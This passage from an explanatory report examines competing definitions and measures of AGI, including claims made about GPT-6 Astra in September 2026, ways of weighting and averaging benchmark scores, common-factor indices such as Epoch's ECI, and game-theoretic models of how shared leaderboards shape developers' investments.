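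Graders would be most likely to disagree about memory. Developers often get around a model's poor memory by putting large amounts of earlier material into its prompt or letting it search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for real breadth. Todd expected GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, to do better than GPT-5 with suitable software around it, especially on memory. A grader who counts that software as part of the system could award up to 10 more points than one who doesn't.

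Todd doubted that GPT-5.4 would reach 100%, but this was a guess. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, which was from the year before. When OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, ARC Prize published ARC-AGI results the same day, so developers and journalists had a fresh score to quote. Someone has to keep running a consensus measure, and grading dozens of abilities by hand for every new model is slow.

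### Defining AGI by work or by learning

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Testing this would require listing the kinds of work that employers pay for, deciding how much each one counts, and checking whether AI does more than half of the total better than people. Todd's informal version of the threshold is that an employer would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. He considered this "clearly not reached" in April 2026.

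An economic definition has some advantages over a test. It concerns something that matters to nearly everyone, and a developer can't meet it by memorising answers. But businesses take time to adopt new technology, so evidence from hiring could appear years after the ability does. The charter also leaves open whether physical work counts, and whether "outperform" means better work or equally good work at a lower price.

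Price changes create a further problem. If AI learns to do tasks that account for 60% of what employers spend on work, and competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 90%, every $100 of the original spending falls to $46, of which only $6 is for the tasks AI can do. Measured at current prices, AI would then outperform people at only 13% of economically valuable work. The system would fail a test it passed at the old prices, even though it had lost no ability.

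Hendrycks and colleagues reject the economic approach because a narrow technology can also be valuable. The iPhone, for example, has earned billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They would apply the same objection to the profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly wrote into a contract.

François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and his ARC-AGI-3 test applies this definition. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the test covers exploring, building a model of how the environment works, setting goals, and planning. Testers compare the number of actions a system uses with the number people use.

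A system can do well by one of these approaches and badly by the other. One trained on millions of examples of every existing job might meet the definition in OpenAI's charter and still be very slow to learn a new job, while one that could master any small game in minutes might be useless in an office.

Defining AGI by learning efficiency also leaves open which resources to count. ARC-AGI-3 counts a model's actions inside each environment, but not the text it was trained on. Joscha Bach, who objects to how much text current models need, could accept an excellent ARC-AGI-3 score and still judge the model inefficient. A system can also learn an ARC-AGI-3 environment quickly, do well in it, and then forget what it learned, whereas the memory tasks in *A Definition of AGI* require a system to remember new material the next day.

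### The claims of September 2026

At a press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level, spiritual concept. In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

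Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted the words "AGI has arrived." It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived* (2026). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with another 400,000 to come. Huang therefore had a commercial interest in the claim.

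Since neither man had named a definition or test, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests researchers had proposed over several decades, and concluded that none was generally accepted. Its evidence included OpenAI's reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. For two older tests, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. These were Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it.

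Some older proposals also require a body. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, which Astra could not do through mathematical ability alone.

The consultancy Forrester published its own definition of AGI in August 2025. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* declares that Astra meets it. The three criteria are learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools, and Forrester describes Astra as "just barely over the thresholds" for two of them. Forrester's first stage of AGI covers a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which many people would call narrow.

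| Definition or test | What a system must do | Evidence by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas's view | Handle an open-ended range of requests | He thinks the first large language models already qualified |
| Turing's imitation game | Pass as a person in typed conversation | AGI Society cites results from earlier GPT models |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Do multi-day tasks in one domain under close supervision | Forrester says that Astra qualifies |
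| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn new environments as efficiently as people do | Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize does not claim that it is AGI |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | Match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | The 2025 update rated AI one level lower |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Score 100% across ten domains | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
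| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten demanding tasks | Marcus used them to dispute Huang's claim |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | Astra has no body |

Marcus (2026) had already responded to the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, where he called the model impressive but wrote that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI. He expected the model to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. When Huang made his announcement, Marcus accused him of offering no evidence or definition and of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

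Marcus cited ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. He did not cite *A Definition of AGI*, which he had helped to write. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The two men agreed that success on eight of them would be strong evidence of generality.

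A system can therefore miss only two of the ten tasks. Three of them are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel. An AI that could do everything an ordinary well-educated adult can do would miss all three and fail, though it would count as AGI under the definition Marcus co-wrote. Forrester's complaint that Marcus had moved the goalposts towards superintelligence seems fair. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who talk about AGI now mean what he would call superintelligence.

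It can also be unclear which system is being tested. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form a computer could check. The AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them. This may not matter under OpenAI's charter, which refers to "systems", but a score on *A Definition of AGI* belongs to a single system.

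Huxiu argues that the dispute itself shows AGI has not arrived, because people would stop arguing once a system had crossed the threshold. This would follow only if everyone had the same threshold in mind, and Agüera y Arcas and Bach, for instance, have different ones. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

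### The case against seeking agreement

Some researchers think the field should not try to agree on a measure of AGI, because AGI is the wrong goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each worse.

An agreed measure would probably help with three of these traps. The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal. "Supercharging bad science" refers to claims so vague that no experiment could refute them. "Generality debt" builds up when developers call a system general but put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. If "AGI" meant a stated score on a stated test, readers would at least know what a company was claiming, and others could check it.

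An agreed measure could make the other three problems worse. People "presume value-neutrality" when they treat a choice about what matters as purely technical. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical skills, uses examples in English and gives speed the same weight as reasoning. These choices are defensible, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge them, but people would easily forget them if the paper's percentage score became widely accepted.

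In the "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite OpenAI's economic definition and the pursuit of top benchmark scores as examples. They doubt that the ARC-AGI tests avoid this problem, given how much media attention the scores receive. "Normalized exclusion" means leaving affected communities and other disciplines out of the choice of goals. A few well-funded companies already have most of the computing power needed for this research, and writing the measure themselves would give them more influence over its goals.

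Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take seriously the reply that researchers need a better definition of AGI. They admit that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps, and that consensus is sometimes crucial, as in the response to climate change. But people usually want AGI as a goal because it gives the whole field one direction, and they think research does better with many directions. They add that people now attach so many hopes and fears to the word that a careful definition would not stop them from exaggerating. If the field must have a single goal, they would prefer it to be benefiting people.

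The best argument for seeking agreement anyway is that companies already use the term AGI and set their own criteria for it, so if researchers abandon the term, its meaning will be left to people with products to sell. *Pathways to AGI* observes that each company's definition tends to follow the strengths of its own models. It cites Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who suggested that some models may already have reached a kind of AGI and pointed to the coding ability of her company's model, Claude. OpenAI has a written definition, but Brockman did not use it when he said that AGI was here.

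Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn that vague goals allow "conceptual arbitrage", in which developers exploit the gap between what they mean by a goal and what outsiders think it means. Both sides therefore want precise claims, but they disagree about whether the field needs one shared target or many separate ones.

Separate targets would be easier to agree on. Todd suggests asking when AI will be able to automate coding, AI research, most remote work or the production of its own chips. People can judge whether AI has reached each target without deciding what intelligence is, and a company that reaches one has no grounds for claiming the others. But these targets have not caught on as replacements for "AGI". Todd notes that almost all relevant online searches are still for "AI" and "AGI", so companies would still gain attention by announcing AGI under their own definitions.

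Writing down a definition in advance is not enough to stop this. Forrester published its criteria a year before Astra, then judged for itself that a model barely meeting two of the three was close enough. An agreed measure would constrain companies only if an independent party ran the test and the passing score left little room for judgement. ARC Prize comes closest to meeting the first condition but declines to name a score that would count as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* has a passing score of 100%, but anyone can do the grading.

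## Can partial progress toward general intelligence be scored at all?

*A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of 57%. Reading that as a little over halfway to general intelligence assumes that abilities add up, so that a system with half of them is half finished. That assumption would be badly wrong if general intelligence appeared only once all the abilities worked together. Even if they do add up, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Researchers have better grounds for ranking AI systems by general ability than for saying how far any of them has come.

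### Could a half-finished AGI be useless?

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), the AGI researchers Goertzel and Wigmore observed that their colleagues could think of tests for a finished AGI, such as earning a university degree, but not for one that was 50% complete. Proposed tests of partial progress included Wozniak's coffee test, answering questions about a story and learning an unfamiliar video game. For each, some researchers thought only a system well on its way to AGI could pass, while others expected that a narrow program could too. Nobody could tell who was right without many people trying hard for a long time.

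Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation begins with "cognitive synergy", the idea that human-level intelligence depends on parts that work together. Suppose it needs ten components. A system with all ten has human-level ability, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six can hardly do anything. Goertzel and Wigmore also assume that, for any given task, someone can build a program that is simpler than the six-component system and does the task better. This might be true because a component that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone.

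If both assumptions hold, a team with six of the ten components would lose to a narrow program on any single test. Other teams could also beat it on a set of tests by bundling several narrow programs. Funders who followed the scores would support the narrow programs and drop the team closest to AGI.

This argument is convenient for anyone with few results. Goertzel and Wigmore were working on their own AGI design, OpenCog, and concluded that developers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results. They admitted that they had proved nothing, and wrote that they would celebrate if someone found a good test. But their argument leaves funders unable to tell a project with six essential components from one with none.

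Language models are hard to reconcile with the first assumption. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage but full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so a system can lack a whole component and still be useful. The second assumption looks weak too. GPT-6 Astra did well on tests of research mathematics, computer use and command-line work, and OpenAI did not build a separate program for each. A pocket calculator is still a cheaper way to multiply, but the assumption requires a simpler program to beat the general system at every task.

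Goertzel and Wigmore could reply that language models are narrow programs, missing something that developers cannot simply add. That may be true, but if every useful incomplete system is classed as narrow, no evidence could count against the hypothesis.

A milder version of the argument still holds. Suppose a month-long project needs ten abilities and fails if any one of them fails. If each ability works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the project succeeds 11% of the time. At 90% each, it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. The average ability score and the project's success rate both describe this progress correctly, but the first rises from 80% to 99% while the second rises from 11% to 90%.

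Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who replied to the essay, suggested looking at how a system acquired a skill. He thought a coffee-making robot would be interesting only if it had first learned the skills leading up to that one. Goertzel answered that a developer could build in the finished skill and program the robot to reveal it step by step.

### How the weights decide the ranking

In the same discussion, Russell Wallace proposed combining many different tests, since a single test can't show what else a system can do. Goertzel replied that the leading system would depend on how the tests were weighted.

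Legg and Hutter's formula, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is the purest example of this problem because it includes every test that a computer could run. It adds up the rewards an agent can expect in every environment, and halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program for it. They measure the program's length in a chosen programming language, which they call the reference machine.

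One of their environments is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the agent earns a reward each time it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

Nobody can calculate the sum, partly because proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can determine which of those will eventually stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, therefore describes the formula as a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real systems directly. Researchers can sample environments and average the results, but they still need weights for the environments.

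Legg and Hutter based their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. These weights produce some sensible scores. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A program that keeps a table of which actions have worked before gets a higher score because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

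But the same rule gives complex environments almost no weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. Much of what people find difficult, such as running a company, would presumably barely affect the score. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score much higher than some machine learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses. If humans scored badly, the measure would be of little use for tracking progress towards human-level AI.

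The weights also depend on the programming language. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. In one language the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. In another language the lengths are swapped.

| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward in card game | Score, first language | Score, second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
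| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.050 | 0.106 |

A ranks as more intelligent under the first language and B under the second, although neither agent has changed. Changing the language alters program lengths by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, but a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed an extreme case in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, using AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score for a given set of weights. In their environment, AIXI's preferred first action earns nothing forever, while any other first action earns full reward forever. If the scoring then gives this environment 99% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. They also proved that, with suitable weights, an agent that does nothing can get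 arbitrarily close to the top score.

Leike and Hutter call the languages behind these results unnatural, and no committee would choose them for a real test. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple languages would make little difference to very capable agents. But researchers have not found a principled way to pick out the natural languages. Requiring a short translator to a standard language doesn't solve this, because someone must still choose the standard.

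The same objection applies, less strongly, to the ten equal weights in *A Definition of AGI*, because another group could reasonably choose different weights.

### What happens when one ability is missing

People who agree on the weights still have to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose two systems take tests in four equally weighted domains. One scores 60% in each, and the other scores 80%, 80%, 79% and 1%. Both have an arithmetic mean of 60%.

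The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. It is still 60% for the even system, but about 27% for the uneven system (the fourth root of 80 × 80 × 79 × 1).

The two averages also weight improvements differently. A ten-point gain in any domain raises the uneven system's arithmetic mean by 2.5 points. Its geometric mean rises to about 49% if the gain is in its weakest domain, but stays at about 27% if the gain is in one of its best.

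Because the arithmetic mean lets strengths hide such a weakness, Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* replaces it with a family of averages that has an adjustable exponent p:

AGI(p) = [(s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes weak scores more heavily still. For the uneven system above, the harmonic mean is about 4%. Fourati doesn't choose a single value of p. The final score is the average of AGI(p) over all values from −1 to 1, or the area under the curve divided by its width.

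Fourati applied this to the ten domain scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, using a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the sum of its published domain scores.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 is still well ahead of GPT-4, but it no longer looks more than halfway to AGI. The paper also simulates a version of GPT-5 that scores 30% instead of zero on long-term memory storage, with all other scores unchanged, and its final score is substantially higher.

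The exact figures are not very reliable because they depend on how the calculation handles zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth. This gives GPT-5 a mean of 16%, though the paper's text describes the same mean as close to zero. If full marks are 1, replacing zero with a thousandth would give about 31% and replacing it with a billionth would give about 8%, even though no memory test could distinguish between the three replacement values.

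The strictness of the measure also depends on how finely testers divide up the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning despite scoring zero on one of the five parts, adapting to feedback. When Fourati takes the geometric mean of the five parts, the score falls to 19% with the original weights and 5% with equal weights. The score for auditory processing falls from 60% to almost nothing. Fourati treats these drops as a sign that the original scores were inflated. But most well-educated adults would also score close to zero on something if testers divided human ability finely enough.

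Fourati supports the final scores by noting that they are close to results on other hard tests. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a difficult set of reasoning problems. This is weak evidence because the percentage on a test depends on how hard the questions are. With easier questions, the same models would have scored higher, and the results would no longer have been close.

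Fourati's objection to the ordinary average is stronger than the replacement Fourati proposes. If some abilities are essential, a measure should reflect that, and the simplest way is to publish the whole capability profile with a minimum score for each essential ability. People would still have to agree on the minimums.

### Why varied tests give unstable rankings

A test of general intelligence needs varied tasks. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) found that variety makes rankings fragile. They compare a benchmark to an election in which the models are candidates and each task is a voter with its own ranking of them.

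Some benchmarks combine only the rankings from each task. A common method counts how often one model beats another on a task. Zhang and Hardt give an example that compares three models on nine tasks and then adds a fourth, D.

| Number of tasks | Order with three models | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

With three models, A and B tie on 10 wins each, and C has 7. After D joins, B has 19 wins and A has 16. (The paper prints 17 for A, which doesn't affect the order.) B moves ahead because D loses to B more often than to A, even though A, B and C are in the same order as before on every task.

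The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no voting system based on rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. No method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- If every task puts A ahead of B, so does the final ranking.
- No single task always decides the final ranking.
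- Whether A finishes ahead of B depends only on how the tasks order A and B.

Arrow's theorem does not cover benchmarks that average scores, but these are fragile in a different way. Suppose someone replaces half the correct answers in one task with random ones. Every model's score moves towards the level of guessing. The models stay in the same order on that task, but the gaps between them shrink, so the task has less influence on the average, just as if someone had lowered its weight.

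Zhang and Hardt measured diversity on a scale from 0, where all tasks rank the models identically, to 1, where the rankings are unrelated. They measured sensitivity by searching for the changes that would most disturb the final ranking. Across seven benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 or 0.77, depending on the measure of ranking change. Across eleven benchmarks that combine rankings, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. The analysis also included artificial benchmarks with identical tasks or random scores, which probably made the relationship look stronger.

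The most fragile real example was the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available language models. Its diversity was 0.82, and the worst-case changes could move a model by 86% of the length of the ranking, or about 85 places out of 100. Even with at least half the answers in each task left intact, a model could move by 45%. SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks that are more alike, had a diversity of 0.13, and the largest move was 33%.

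No honest organiser would produce these worst cases on purpose, and rankings change easily when many models have nearly the same score. A model that beats its rivals on every task stays first however the organisers weight the scores. The risk that the weighting decides the winner is greatest when the leading models have different strengths, which is also when people most want a benchmark to show which one is ahead.

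### Do scores on different tests rise together?

If every test ranked AI systems in roughly the same order, the weight given to each test would hardly matter. Human results come close to this, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called g. Goertzel warned in 2011 that machines need not follow the same pattern. Skill at verbal analogies is a good indicator of wider ability in humans, but the programs that solved them at the time could do little else.

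Recent models look more like people in this respect. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of tests for AI agents, uses principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between systems. This combination accounts for 67.1% of the variation when the scores are for whole benchmarks, but only 32.0% when they are for individual tasks. Part of the drop may be noise, since success on a single task involves more luck than an average over hundreds. The analysis compares only 16 systems on 5,896 tasks, so a different selection of systems might change both figures.

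The research group Epoch AI has turned this pattern into a working measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents a single scale that combined nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch and later 41. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. A model has a capability C, and a benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is

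score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. When α is large, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark soon saturates.

The index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scored 40% on an early benchmark, a newer model scored 90% on that benchmark and 30% on a harder one, and the latest model was tested only on the harder one and scored 70%. The newer model's scores on both benchmarks let the index place all three models on one scale. This answers one objection to replacing tests as they saturate, because the scale can continue after each test stops being useful.

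However, the basic index assumes that models differ along a single dimension, so it does not prove that they do. Its scale also has no natural endpoint. Epoch AI says that an index value is an abstract number on its own, and publishes curves that convert it back into expected scores on each benchmark.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI laboratory Ai2, allows for more than one dimension. The researchers used a program to analyse how 100 language models answered more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. The program found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, had a correlation of 0.97 with the reasoning dimension. The correlation was 0.81 for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.70 for a test of competition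 mathematics.

The analysis also showed that some tests measure something other than their stated subject. BBQ is a test of social bias, but its scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and almost not at all with safety. A model can do badly on BBQ because the model loses track of who is who in a story.

The two dimensions partly reflect the choice of benchmarks, since six of the 16 test reasoning and ten test safety. Ai2 acknowledges that another selection could produce different dimensions. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier. The study supports the idea that reasoning tests share a common factor, but it can't show that the factor extends to vision, long-term memory or physical work.

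### Would one common factor be enough?

A strong common factor would make a single ranking defensible. If most tests agree on which models are better, the order does not depend much on which tests a committee picks or how it weights them. Diversity in Zhang and Hardt's sense would be low, so the ranking would be stable. A plain average might even be enough, since Ai2 found that it was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on randomly chosen unseen questions.

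A common factor may reflect general growth rather than a single ability. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together because both increase with age. Newer language models usually have more computing power, more data and better training than older ones, all of which can raise scores on many tests at once. Comparing models of similar size and date would help separate a shared ability from general growth. If the correlations between scores came mostly from growth, they could weaken as soon as developers began to specialise.

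Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that every system lacks, because it relies on differences between systems. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so a test of it would have contributed nothing to a common factor. An index could therefore rise for years while a component that Goertzel and Wigmore would consider essential stayed at zero.

A common factor also doesn't show how far away human level is. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits Epoch's scale into four kinds of ability and adds human scores for comparison. By its estimate, the best models in the summer of 2026 were reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks, which require a system to act on its own. On fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, they had probably passed the average person but not human experts. A single number can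 rank the models, but it can't mark human level on every axis if they reach that level on different axes at different times.

Raji and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that expanding a benchmark would not make it general, because any dataset is finite and reflects the circumstances and opinions of the people who made it. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms have arbitrary themes, such as carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

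Benchmarks of vision and language depend on choices about what to include. GLUE's creators, whose benchmark preceded SuperGLUE, gathered 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then eliminated many for practical reasons such as licensing. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India. An image search in Hindi would have produced quite different pictures of a wedding. A consensus measure of AGI would require many more such choices.

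A finite set of tests can in principle represent a much larger range of tasks. An opinion poll of 1,000 people can represent a country because pollsters know roughly who lives there and can sample from them. Researchers have no such list of intellectual tasks, but they could check whether a measure predicts how models will do on new tests. They would fix the measure first, then have people who had no part in creating it write the tests.

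Existing results only partly answer Raji and colleagues' objection. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the answers it had not seen, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's overall score on the benchmark, but the questions came from the same 16 benchmarks as the answers it had seen. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tasks from other benchmarks gave better predictions than tasks from the same benchmark in 17 of 54 cases, which suggests that some abilities are shared across tests. A harder trial would use an ability that the original collection left out, such as remembering a colleague's preferences for several months. If the index predicted those scores too, the objection would be much weaker.

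## How does a shared score change what developers work on?

A company that trains AI models has limited staff, data and computing power. If customers and journalists follow one score, the company has a reason to devote more of those resources to raising it. Several research groups have modelled this choice as a game between developers, and others have examined how developers behave on real leaderboards. Their work suggests that a shared score can redirect effort without making every developer build the same system.

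### A contest over several skills

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, describe a game in which each developer divides an investment among skills such as coding, mathematics and writing. Developers differ in how much ability they gain for the same money. Users then compare the systems in pairs, and each developer tries to win as many comparisons as possible without spending too much:

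payoff of developer i = average over rivals j of {sum over skills k of w(k) × σ[θᵢ(k) − θⱼ(k)]} − c(sᵢ)

Here θᵢ(k) is developer i's ability at skill k, and w(k) is the weight of that skill in the overall score. The function σ turns a difference in ability into a probability of winning. A common choice is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives two equal systems a 50% chance each. The last term, c(sᵢ), is the cost of developer i's total investment sᵢ.

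The game is in a Nash equilibrium when no developer could do better by changing only its own investment. Raman and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if returns on investment diminish fast enough. An equilibrium may not exist if a tiny lead wins almost every comparison, because the developer in second place can always gain by overtaking the leader.

Two developers end up with similar capability profiles if investment brings similar gains for both and the equilibrium is stable. Their profiles can differ if each has a comparative advantage, meaning a lasting relative strength in improving different skills.

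The paper gives an example with two developers, A and B, and two equally weighted skills. A developer's ability at a skill is its productivity in that skill × ln(1 + investment). A has a productivity of 1 in the first skill and 1/4 in the second, and B has the reverse. Each unit of investment costs 1/18.

Suppose each developer invests one unit in its strong skill and nothing in its weak one. Its ability is then ln 2, or about 0.69, in the strong skill and zero in the weak one. It wins 2/3 of comparisons on the strong skill and 1/3 on the weak one, or half overall. Whether A should change anything depends on how the gain from a little more investment compares with its cost.

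| Where A invests a little more | Weight of skill | Extra wins per unit of ability | Ability per unit invested | Total gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its strong skill | 1/2 | 2/9 | 1/2 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| Its weak skill | 1/2 | 2/9 | 1/4 | 1/36 | 1/18 |

More investment in the strong skill would only just break even, and investment in the weak skill would return half of what was put in. Returns diminish, so a larger change would not help either. B faces the same figures with the skills swapped. This is an equilibrium because neither developer has a reason to change its investments.

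Each developer invests 1/18 and wins half the comparisons. It would also have won half if neither had invested, so the competition leaves both developers slightly worse off, though it gives users two better systems. But if A alone stopped investing, its payoff would fall from about 0.44 to 0.42.

The specialisation depends on the gap in productivity between the two skills. If each developer's productivity in its weaker skill rose above 1/2, each would invest in that skill too. If both developers had a productivity of 1 in both skills, each would invest 1.25 units in each skill and they would build identical systems.

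Whoever sets the score's weights can redirect developers' effort. If the score gives A's strong skill a weight of 3/4 and B's a weight of 1/4, A invests about 1.67 units in the new equilibrium and B only about 0.12. Both still specialise, but most of the work now goes into A's skill. Total investment falls slightly, from 2 units to about 1.8.

Shared weights can also lead very different developers to build systems with similar capabilities. In another of the paper's examples, the second skill counts for 65% of the score. Two rival developers can each improve it most cheaply through a different kind of investment, so they spend their money in completely different ways but end up with almost identical capability profiles.

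### Win rates and the pressure to be alike

Donahue and Raghavan (2026) find stronger pressure towards uniformity in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*. In their game, developers start with different strengths, but none has a lasting advantage in improving at a particular task.

When two systems compete, every comparison that one gains is one that the other loses. A small improvement wins the most extra comparisons on tasks where the systems are closest. If one task is split 50–50 and another 90–10, the same small improvement wins either developer nearly three times as many extra comparisons on the first. Both developers therefore work on that task, although users who can choose a different system for each task would gain more if the developers improved on different tasks.

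Donahue and Raghavan propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies the chance that users pick an answer by how valuable the answer is to them. This gives a developer more reason to improve its system on tasks where users already choose it. They compared this measure with the ordinary win rate, using data from a conversation benchmark with 13 tasks. The developer of a hypothetical new model had 120 points of quality to spread across the tasks, with at most 10 on each. It would maximise the ordinary win rate by giving every task between about 6 and 10 points, but would maximise the weighted win rate by giving twelve tasks 10 points each and the other none. The second model improved users' results more, because they could use other models for the remaining task.

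This works against what most people want from a measure of AGI, because a score that encourages a useful variety of products may discourage breadth in any one of them. A system with full marks on twelve tasks and zero on another has the kind of gap that Fourati's averages penalise. The weighted win rate also requires users to rate how good an answer is, which they do less reliably than choosing between two answers.

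### What the rankings and usage data show

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

Raman and colleagues analysed Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories including coding, mathematics and creative writing. To isolate relative strengths, they took each developer's best model and subtracted its overall strength and the average level of each category. They then measured how similar the remaining profiles were, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity was −0.048, almost the same as the −0.051 they got by shuffling the results.

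Developers' models had different strengths, though some developers resembled each other. Google's and Meta's models were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations, and relatively weak at coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively good at following instructions and handling long requests. Some differences lasted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was consistently above or consistently below its expected level in every quarter. Overall specialisation rose at first and later declined.

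This method cannot detect a change that all developers make together. If a popular leaderboard led every company to put more work into coding, the average coding level would rise, and the researchers would subtract that rise before comparing profiles. The results are evidence against developers becoming identical, but they do not show whether a shared score moved them all in the same direction.

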